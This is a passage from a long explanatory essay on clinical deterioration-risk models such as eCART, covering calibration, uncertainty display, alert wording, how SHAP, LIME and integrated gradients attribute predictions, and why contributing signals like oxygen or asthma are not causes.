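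Nothing on her screen would reveal the error. Her vital signs and predicted risk are the same as before, and so is her place in the ranking if all the predictions are too high by the same proportion. The error therefore doesn't affect a nurse who uses the model only to decide whom to see first, but it can distort decisions that compare the number with a threshold. Predictions that are too low can be harmless here. eCART appears to tend to predict 11% where the observed rate is about 13%, which would leave the invented patient above the threshold.

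A hospital can check for this problem by counting how many of its own patients with predictions near 11% had the event, but it needs enough patients. If the true rate is 11%, chance alone will usually produce about 5 to 17 events among 100 patients, so 5 events would not show that the prediction is too high. Among 400 patients, the hospital should expect about 44 events, and chance would be very unlikely to produce as few as 20. The hospital should count patients rather than scores, because one patient who stays on the ward for a week can generate hundreds of scores. Once it knows the local rates, it can correct the displayed probabilities.

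Individual users are poorly placed to judge a system's calibration themselves. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 people made decisions with AI systems whose stated confidence was accurate, too high or too low, and most did not recognise how well calibrated their system was. A ward nurse has even less chance of noticing poor calibration, because at event rates of 5% or 11% she would have to remember the outcomes of many dozens of patients.

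### Showing how reliable the estimate is

Some clinicians in the interview studies asked for a sign of how certain the system was. One option is a range, such as "11%, probably between 7% and 16%". If the visit has to happen now or not at all, the clinician can still decide, even though this range includes the 10% threshold. The expected gain changes in a straight line with p, so only the average of the plausible values matters, and here that is about 11%. The range is useful when the clinician can wait for more information. If it is wide because several blood results are missing, repeating the tests may be the best next step.

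Another option is to show how well the system performed on past cases resembling the current one. Wang et al. (2026) recommend this for clinical systems in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a controlled study of 272 people. Information about similar cases improved participants' decisions, but stating the system's overall accuracy did not.

Those people were not clinicians. The study is evidently *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), whose participants were American adults from the recruitment site Prolific. They judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, a task the researchers chose partly because it needs no expertise. Each participant did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

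One group worked without the AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer along with either a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar individuals next to the overall 80%. To calculate accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right within the person's subgroup.

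Participants who worked alone got 78.0% of the cases right. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 79.0%, and those who also saw its overall accuracy got 79.6%, but neither improvement was significant. Participants did significantly better than those working alone when the AI's answer came with its accuracy for similar individuals (81.5%) or its confidence (82.5%), a gain of between one and two cases in 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI in a separate batch, which makes the comparison somewhat weaker than a fully randomised one.

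The 2026 abstract singles out information about similar cases, but showing the AI's confidence helped at least as much. The abstract also describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which is hard to reconcile with the original results. The researchers had chosen the cases so that in half of the AI's errors, both its confidence and its accuracy for similar individuals were misleadingly high. In those cases, compared with participants who saw only the answer, the odds of following the wrong answer were about 1.9 times as high for those who also saw the accuracy for similar individuals and about 2.8 times as high for those who also saw the AI's confidence. The difference between these last two groups was not significant. When the figures were correctly low, both groups followed wrong answers less often. A miscalibrated risk estimate of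 11% would mislead people in the same way as the misleadingly high figures did.

An overall accuracy figure is the same for everyone, so it can't separate these cases. In the skin cancer task of *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants working alone were right in only 53% of cases, far below the AI. Yet more than half of them correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. People in that position would benefit from knowing when to trust their own judgment.

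For the invented patient, the equivalent of accuracy on similar cases would be a local count, such as "of 400 patients here after bowel surgery with a predicted risk near 11%, 44 deteriorated". This extrapolates from the experiment, where each income guess was either right or wrong, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 11% was correct. The participants also got feedback within seconds, while a nurse may go off shift before anyone knows what happened to her patient. A trial with ward clinicians would be needed to find out whether such a count changes what they do.

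### Description or instruction

The hospital also has to decide whether the alert should only describe a risk, as in "11% risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours", or tell the clinician what to do, as in "Call the rapid response team". *Owning Decisions* points out that a system which recommends actions has to presuppose value judgments. In the threshold formula, these are the values of B and C. The paper adds that descriptive information isn't neutral either. In a deterioration model, for example, someone decided that an intensive care transfer should count as a bad outcome and that 24 hours was the right window.

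Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the effect of the wording. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

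Some participants had no AI advice. The rest saw output from either an unbiased language model or one deliberately biased to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The output was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased instructions, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased descriptions, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79. Neither differed significantly from 1, but the intervals around them are wide enough that a moderate bias could remain.

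Descriptions also weakened the influence of good advice. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the odds were 1.57 times as high as when it did not. If a model is usually right, describing risks instead of recommending actions therefore loses some of its benefit as well as reducing the harm from its errors. The two versions differed in content as well as wording, because when the model predicted no risk of violence, the descriptive version showed nothing and the other recommended medical help. Choosing between police and medical help for a stranger on the phone is also very different from deciding whether to see a ward patient.

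Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to their descriptive flags, which is a reason to show the 11% as a plain statement of risk. But the nurses in Brisbane wanted to know what to do at each score. A hospital can tell them in its own protocol, for example "at 10% or more, examine the patient and phone the surgical junior". The instruction then comes from people who know the ward, have checked the local event rate and can change the threshold when that rate changes.

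## How the top contributing signals are calculated

The bars on the invented patient's chart divide up the 9-percentage-point gap between her predicted risk of 11% and the ward average of 2%. This gap is harder to divide in a gradient-boosted model than in one that only adds its inputs together, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The software therefore needs a rule for sharing out effects that several inputs produce jointly. The most common rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its players.

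### Adding the inputs in every order

Suppose players join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the team's winnings rise when they join. That credit depends on who is already in the team, so Shapley averaged it over every possible joining order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to predictions and called the method SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output.

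The calculation starts from a baseline, usually a set of past patients. Their average prediction stands for a patient about whom nothing is known. The software then reveals the real patient's values one at a time and records how far the average prediction moves at each step. Once it has revealed them all, the prediction is the patient's own. It repeats this for every order, and an input's attribution is the average of the changes it made:

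φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all M! orders

M is the number of inputs, and M! is the number of ways to order them. S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

Adding the inputs in any order leads from the baseline to the patient's prediction, so the attributions always add up to the difference between the two. Lundberg and Lee also require that an absent input get an attribution of zero, and that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that input's contribution. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. This is a strong argument for SHAP, but it does not specify how to calculate v(S).

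For a model with 97 inputs, like eCART, the number of possible orders has 152 digits, so software samples a tiny share of them or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the branching structure of tree models to calculate the values quickly.

### Two correct answers for one patient

Most models need a value for every input, so to calculate v(S), the software fills in the missing inputs with values from baseline patients. The result can depend heavily on how it chooses those values.

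A much simpler model than eCART might give every patient a risk of 1% and add 10 percentage points if the respiratory rate is 25 or more. One patient in ten on the ward has a rate that high, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The invented patient, at 26 breaths a minute, has a predicted risk of 11%. The record also shows which patients have a high oxygen need. On this ward, they are the same patients who have a high respiratory rate, but the model doesn't use oxygen need.

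The software can fill in a missing input with the value from a randomly chosen baseline patient, or it can choose only among baseline patients who match the invented patient on the known inputs. The table shows the average prediction for each method.

| What is known about her | Missing inputs filled in independently | Missing inputs filled in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
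| High respiratory rate | 11% | 11% |
| High oxygen need | 2% | 11% |
| Both | 11% | 11% |

With independent filling, her respiratory rate raises the prediction by 9 points in either order and her oxygen need never changes it, so respiratory rate gets all 9 points. With matching, all the patients who share her high oxygen need also have a high respiratory rate, and their predicted risk is 11%. Whichever input comes first therefore gets 9 points and the other gets none, so each gets 4.5 points when the two orders are averaged.

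Both calculations apply Shapley's formula correctly, and both sets of bars add up to 9 points. But one chart has a single contributing signal and the other has two of equal size.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with matching, then assumed that inputs were independent to make the calculation practical. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the resulting method, independent filling, was better than matching. Like the ward above, one of their examples has two inputs that are always equal and a model that uses only one. Matching gives the unused input a non-zero attribution even though changing it would never change the output. In their view, the way to find out what an input does inside a model is to set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they usually are, which is what independent filling does.

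But independent filling also creates patients who don't exist, such as someone breathing 26 times a minute who needs no extra oxygen. This is harmless in the simple model. In a model that uses both inputs, part of the attribution would come from predictions about patients unlike any in the training data. Matching avoids this problem but is much harder, because hardly any two past patients match on 40 values at once, so developers have to estimate what matching patients would look like.

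Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include SHAP's inventors, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent ranking, because it contained the inputs the model used. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover those genes from a model. This time the ranking from matching found more of them, because it spread credit to related genes that the model had left out.

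Matching can even give credit to a variable the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality in 25,535 people from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received part of the credit and the shares of the model's actual inputs shrank.

A bar chart on a ward is supposed to explain the model's score, so independent filling suits it better. Chen and colleagues also recommend independent filling for most uses of explainable AI. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version that uses knowledge of how the inputs influence one another. A hospital would have to supply that knowledge for every input.

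### Choosing the baseline

The invented patient's bar also depends on who the software compares her with. The simple model predicts 11% for her in every row of this table.

| Baseline | Average prediction | Her bar for respiratory rate |
|---|---|---|
| Her ward, where 10% have a high rate | 2% | +9 points |
| A unit where half the patients have a high rate | 6% | +5 points |
| Only patients with a high rate | 11% | 0 |
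| Her own values six hours ago | 1% | +10 points |

The third baseline gives her respiratory rate a contribution of zero, although it is the only reason her predicted risk is above 1%. The last baseline explains the rise in her own predicted risk, which is closest to what clinicians mean when they ask what has changed.

An average can also be an odd baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the "average" patient in the data may not be typical. In the simple model, the average risk is 2%, but every patient's risk is either 1% or 11%.

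Even a single product can use different baselines. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype that helps doctors assess chronic liver disease. For its tree models, the baseline came from the trees, which store how many training patients followed each branch. For two other kinds of model tested, the baseline was a sample of 32 training records. A clinician couldn't tell from the finished bars which baseline was used.

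### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the complex model with a simple one for records similar to the patient's. The software makes many altered copies of her record, runs the complex model on each, and fits a small regression to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It uses the regression's coefficients as the attributions.

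LIME's result depends on which altered copies count as close to the invented patient. If every copy has a respiratory rate between 25 and 27, the simple model predicts 11% for all of them and LIME gives respiratory rate a weight of zero. If some copies have a rate below 25, the weight is positive. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that its attributions need not add up to the prediction. They also found the only weighting of the copies that makes the regression produce Shapley values, which is used in a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP.

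Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It starts from one baseline patient and changes all the inputs together, in small equal steps, until they reach the real patient's values. At each step it measures the slope, meaning how fast the output would change if one input moved slightly. An input's attribution is its average slope along the way, multiplied by the total change in that input:

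attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the patient, x′ is the baseline patient, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. These attributions also add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the patient and the baseline. The method works poorly for gradient-boosted trees because their output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero between them.

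Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model's output is a × b², where a is respiratory rate and b is oxygen need, both rescaled to be 0 for the baseline patient and 1 for the real one. Both methods divide a total credit of 1 between the inputs. SHAP gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values. Integrated gradients gives respiratory rate one third and oxygen need two thirds, because as both rise together from 0 to 1, the output is twice as sensitive to oxygen need as to respiratory rate.

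### From attributions to a top three

A ward screen has no room for 97 bars, so the developer has to choose which to show. Many models add up their terms as log-odds and convert the total into a probability at the end. SHAP can divide up either quantity, and the units affect which bars the developer chooses.

A signal's contribution can look very different in log-odds and in probability. A contribution of 0.7 in log-odds raises a 1% risk to 2%, but an 11% risk to almost 20%. Near certainty, a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of an emergency triage note with two warning signs that duplicate each other. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, so the sign looks unimportant when its contribution is measured in probability.

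The units can also change the ranking. Suppose a second patient has a baseline risk of 1%. A model adds 3.0 to his log-odds for his lactate and 1.3 for his breathing, and subtracts 1.2 for his steady blood pressure, which brings his predicted risk to 18.3%. In log-odds, breathing ranks second. In percentage points, the Shapley values are 18.5 for lactate, 9.5 for breathing and −10.6 for blood pressure, so blood pressure ranks second and would replace breathing on a screen with room for only two signals.

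Probability units are easier to read, but the bars may not add up to the displayed probability if the developer calculates them before calibration. If the correction for eCART's balanced training data simply shifted the log-odds, a patient shown as 11% would have had a raw output of about 90%, and the bars would add up to 90% instead of 11%. Bars in log-odds would stay the same after this correction, because it would shift the baseline and the patient's output by the same amount. HepDecide's attributions also explain its models before calibration.

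Developers usually rank signals by the size of their contribution, whether they raise or lower the risk. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) uses each patient's three largest attributions, positive or negative, and HepDecide uses the five largest. If the screen doesn't show each signal's direction, a clinician could mistake the second patient's steady blood pressure for a warning sign.

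Related inputs can keep each other off the list of top signals. Suppose the invented patient's real model has three inputs for breathing, and the largest parts of her 9-point gap are as follows.

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2.0 |
| Age | 1.8 |
| Current respiratory rate | 1.6 |
| Highest respiratory rate in 24 hours | 1.5 |
| Rise in respiratory rate over six hours | 1.2 |
| All other inputs together | 0.9 |

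Ranked individually, the top three signals would be oxygen, age and current respiratory rate. If the developer adds up the three breathing inputs, respiratory rate comes first with 4.3 points, ahead of oxygen and age. When a model uses more versions of the same measurement, each version gets a smaller share of the contribution, so without grouping, the most important measurement may not appear near the top.

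The remaining 0.9 points are also easy to misread because they are a net figure. They could combine 2.4 points that raise her risk with 1.5 that lower it, spread over dozens of inputs. Each input's contribution would be too small to display, but together they would matter more than her age.

Tokatlı reports that HepDecide's five highest-ranked inputs accounted for 57.9% of total attribution in a model for inflamed fatty liver, 72.6% in one for cirrhosis and 69.0% in one for survival with liver cancer. A list of only those five therefore leaves out between 27% and 42%. Tokatlı chose five partly because five signals fit on one dashboard panel and in a one-sentence narrative.

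These shares come from the average size of each input's attribution across many patients, so the top five signals for a single patient may account for much more or much less. The models also had only 12 or 13 inputs, while eCART has 97. If every input mattered equally, any five would account for 42% of the attribution in a 12-input model and 5% in eCART. The fatty liver figure isn't quite comparable with the other two because its attributions were in the model's raw units and theirs were in probabilities.

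### When the list changes

A small change in a patient's measurements can reorder the list of top signals. In the simple model, a respiratory rate of 25 gives a predicted risk of 11% and a bar of +9 points. At 24, the predicted risk is 1%, which is below the ward average, so the bar becomes −1. If a nurse counted one breath fewer per minute, the top signal would disappear, although this would reflect a real change in the model's prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near such decision boundaries.

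A list that changes while the prediction stays the same is more confusing. In the ungrouped table above, the current respiratory rate is third by 0.1 points, so a tiny change could replace it with the highest rate of the past 24 hours while the predicted risk stays at 11%. Random sampling can also change the list when nothing about the patient has changed. For one kind of model, Tokatlı's software sampled ten orders of the inputs, but 12 inputs can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Another sample of ten orders could rank two signals differently if their contributions are close.

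Hospitals also retrain their models, and a retrained model could use oxygen instead of respiratory rate and make the same predictions, because high respiratory rate and high oxygen need always occur together on the invented ward. With independent filling, all 9 points would then move from respiratory rate to oxygen. With matching, both models would give each input 4.5 points. This is stable, but it misreports which input each model uses and leaves the two signals tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that whenever inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete.

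Different explanation methods often disagree about the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, then about their direction and order. Most did not think the sizes of the contributions were comparable across methods, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things.

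Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top signals that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. If one method lists the invented patient's respiratory rate, oxygen and age, and another lists oxygen, respiratory rate and lactate, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

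They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on models trained on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several people. The methods seemed to agree more on which inputs belonged in the top five, but there were only seven inputs, so any two such lists must share at least three.

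Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, which had 20 inputs, and tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. For the news articles, where every word was an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. None of the data was clinical, so these results can't show how often methods would disagree about a deterioration model. They suggest, though, that methods may disagree more about a model with 97 inputs than about one with seven.

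Another survey asked roughly two dozen researchers and data scientists which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. In the Australian interviews, clinicians shown two conflicting lists had no better way to choose between them.

Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things, as in the 9-and-0 and 4.5-and-4.5 charts, so disagreement doesn't prove that either list is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Users would then see fewer conflicting lists, but agreement wouldn't prove that a list is right, because several methods could share the same mistake.

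### Why a bar can't predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can't, in general, be used to infer how a model's prediction would change if an input changed. A long bar for respiratory rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted risk would fall if the patient breathed more slowly, though someone who sees it will probably assume so.

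The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Even in a model with a single input, the bar for a signal doesn't show how the predicted risk would change if the signal changed. Suppose two models use only respiratory rate, and both predict an 11% risk for a patient taking 26 breaths a minute and average 2% across the ward. Completeness requires the bar to be +9 points in both. But in the first model the risk keeps rising with respiratory rate, while in the second it peaks at 24 and is already falling by 26. If the patient's breathing slowed slightly, her predicted risk would fall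 in the first model and rise in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any patient, any input and any two ways the model might behave near the patient, as long as two assumptions hold. First, the input must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. Second, the models under consideration must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which reasonably large neural networks can do.

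Under these assumptions, a test that uses the attribution alone to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising here" and "falling here", can't do better than tossing a coin, because its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Gradient-boosted trees don't meet the second assumption as written, because they produce jumps instead of sloping lines, but the example with one input also works with jumps.

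The theorem is about the worst case, because it requires a test to work for every model in a flexible class. A test might work better on the models that hospitals train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five standard tables of data and three sets of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the area around the case, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the baseline, and the researchers saw no way to know the right baseline in advance. None of the five tables contained patient data, so the experiments don't measure how well these methods would do on a ward.

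*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives related examples in which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one or assign a relevant input zero. Because these values are exact, sampling error can't explain the failures, but the examples can't show how common such failures are.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and then running the model again with changed inputs. A broad question can require many runs. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000. A narrow question needs far fewer. To find out what the model would predict for the invented patient at 20 breaths a minute, the software can enter 20 and run the model once. Someone still has to decide whether to change her highest rate of the past 24 hours as well. The answer describes the model's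 output, not what would happen to her.

### Stating the baseline, grouping inputs and using readable models

Chen and colleagues consider each of the two ways of filling in missing inputs meaningful in its proper context, and they don't regard the conflict between them as a critical flaw in Shapley values. On that view, a bar chart needs a label describing the calculation. From the label "Compared with all patients on this ward", a clinician would know that +9 points is measured from 2%. The technical documentation could state how the software fills in missing inputs. A label like this keeps two correct charts from seeming to contradict each other, but it doesn't show what would happen if the respiratory rate changed.

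Grouping correlated inputs removes more of the difficulty. If the simple model's chart has one bar called "breathing and oxygen", that bar is 9 points with either independent filling or matching. It also stays at 9 if the hospital retrains the model and the new version uses oxygen instead of respiratory rate. The chart no longer shows which of the two measurements the model used, but this matters little to a nurse who is going to check both at the bedside. Grouping is harder when the correlations cross clinical boundaries, for example when lactate rises along with respiratory rate, because no short label would cover such a group.

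The hospital can also choose a model that is simple enough to read. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, independent filling gives a SHAP value that anyone can check by hand:

attribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and most methods describe these models correctly. In logistic regression, this holds for log-odds but not for probabilities, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. Correlation between inputs can still cause confusion if the developer uses matching, as happened with the credit for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' linear mortality model.

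A readable model may also predict well enough. In HepDecide's test data, the complex cirrhosis model had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.92 for FIB-4, an established formula that uses age and three blood results. Only five of the 121 test patients had cirrhosis, too few to establish which is better. The complex model's top signal was the platelet count, as a liver specialist would expect, but this plausible explanation isn't evidence that the model predicts better than the formula.

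Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, used attributions to improve a readable model instead of explaining a complex one. They predicted falls and related injuries in 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. They started with a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, with 58 inputs. They then trained a complex forest of decision trees on the same data and used SHAP to find curved relationships, pairs of inputs whose effects depended on each other, and inputs to drop.

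The original Cox model had a C-index, a measure of ranking similar to the AUROC, of 0.805. With all the changes it reached 0.815, close to the forest's 0.820. Most of the improvement came with 221 added terms for pairs of inputs, too many for a clinician to take in at the bedside. Dropping 22 of the original model's 58 inputs alone lowered its C-index by only 0.001, so in this case a list of 36 weights ranked patients almost as well as the forest.

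## Why a contributing signal is not a cause

The simple model used so far to explain attributions did not include the invented patient's oxygen. In a model that does, "needs 4 litres of oxygen" raises her predicted risk. Turning the oxygen off would therefore lower her predicted risk, but it would harm her.

### Changing the input and changing the patient

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Of 1,000 past patients who breathed as fast as she does, 200 had failing lungs, and staff gave all of them oxygen. The other 800 had a milder problem and got none. Of the 200 on oxygen, 22 (11%) deteriorated, compared with 24 (3%) of the other 800. A model trained on these records, whose only input is whether a patient is on oxygen, will predict an 11% risk of deterioration for a patient on oxygen and a 3% risk for a patient without it.

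Suppose that 60 of the 200 patients, or 30%, would have deteriorated without oxygen. The records can't show this, because everyone with failing lungs received oxygen.

| | With oxygen | Without oxygen | Apparent effect of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 11% | 3% | +8 points |
| True risk for a patient with failing lungs | 11% | 30% | −19 points |

Typing a lower number into the oxygen field changes only the model's input, so the prediction drops to 3% even if the nurse made a typing error and the oxygen is still running. Actually closing the valve cuts off the patient's oxygen and raises her risk to 30%.

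Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do". They write the risk among patients who happen to be off oxygen as P(event | oxygen off), which is 3% here. The risk if someone took a patient like her off oxygen is P(event | do(oxygen off), failing lungs), which is 30%.

A SHAP chart for this model would give oxygen a bar of +6.4 points, because the average prediction for the 1,000 patients is 4.6%. The bar accurately describes oxygen's contribution to the prediction, but a reader would be wrong to interpret it as what oxygen does to the patient.

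For most inputs, the right response is less obvious than it is for oxygen, which hardly any clinician would turn off because of a bar chart. In the German interviews, a cardiologist worried that a similar display about haemoglobin could lead someone to order an inappropriate transfusion.

### How an input can predict without causing

Oxygen predicts deterioration because staff give it to sicker patients, and many drugs predict bad outcomes for the same reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model that predicts readmission within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 94%, and the six most important inputs were all drugs from the last hospital stay, including several cancer drugs and ondansetron, which treats nausea from chemotherapy. Withholding ondansetron would not keep this patient out of hospital. The researchers read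 the doses as a sign of aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that might not be responding well.

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look protective. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's models was a set of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

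The pattern in the data was real. According to the project's doctors, hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that made these patients' risk low. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later retelling, says only that such patients were "probably" admitted immediately, so the doctors' explanation is a well-informed inference.

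The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and correct it. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found, for instance in pregnant women.

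Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 patients from the old project, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know how many patients die with the care they usually get, but a clinician deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

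Someone can repair the readable model by setting the asthma weight to zero or making it positive. The new weight is based on clinical judgment, since the records don't contain patients with asthma who received ordinary care. Deleting asthma and retraining the model may be less effective, because retraining could shift part of the misleading negative weight to a related input such as wheezing.

Other inputs reflect what staff already suspect. In the pneumonia data, patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower predicted risk, which suggests that doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked well. Cancelling the test would lower a patient's predicted risk without making her safer.

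In *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) trained a neural network on more than 21,000 intensive care stays to predict death in hospital, using every charted event, laboratory result and fluid output. A visit from a priest was highly indicative of death, as were recording instructions about resuscitation and assigning consent to a next of kin. These tend to happen when staff or relatives already expect the patient to die.

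Preventing a priest's visit would not prevent a patient's death. The resuscitation instruction is harder to classify, because it reflects what staff expect and also changes what they do if the patient's heart stops. Deasy and colleagues call these signals tautologies and suggest that a clinician who sees them on a ranked list could ignore them, but they would still affect the score. Abgrall and colleagues point out that if the pattern of religious visits changed, the model's predictions could become wrong, and staff might act too slowly or intervene needlessly.

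A signal and an outcome can also share a cause. If the invented patient's bowel is leaking, the resulting infection makes her breathe faster and more likely to die. Morphine would slow her breathing and lower her score, but it wouldn't close the leak, and it could hide a warning sign.

Finally, a signal may come from the way someone recorded the data. In the pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, and nobody has one between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the dataset uses 0 for any normal rate, so a heart rate of 0 in this model means a healthy one. The model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that retirement and a change of insurance may explain the first, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out an artefact.

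### Two displays that invite the mistake

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation for a neural network that predicts the same event as eCART. One type is a counterfactual, which software produces by searching the records of 100 other patients for values to copy into the patient's record. The software replaces as few inputs as it can to bring the prediction below the 95th percentile of risk.

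In the published example, the software replaced four inputs to create a new record with a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, a higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Dotted red lines show these values next to the patient's own.

This display shows only that the model's prediction would fall below the threshold with those four sets of values in the record. Brown and colleagues define a counterfactual this way. But a busy reader who sees a lower red line for oxygen may take it as a target for treatment. The other lines aren't safe instructions either. If a patient's heart is racing because she is bleeding, a drug that slows it may make her worse.

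The chart makes more sense as a description of a lower-risk patient. A recovering patient needs less oxygen and breathes more slowly, and a nurse can watch for those changes. The caption "Values typical of a lower-risk patient" would suit the chart better than "What would lower the risk".

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" as an example of a counterfactual statement. Ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians reviewed three cases with several kinds of explanation. They rated counterfactual statements as a group, rather than this particular example, at an average of 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness. One clinician liked them because "I can tell the patient what to change".

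Nothing in the preprint justifies saying that to a patient. Its main dataset has 303 records with 13 clinical measurements each, and the study includes no causal analysis. A model trained on such data compares people with different cholesterol levels, who also differ in age, diet and medication. Someone who takes a statin because of heart disease may have lower cholesterol than a healthy person, which would make low cholesterol look dangerous. The 15% is also ambiguous. If the patient's risk is 20%, it could mean a fall to 17% or to 5%.

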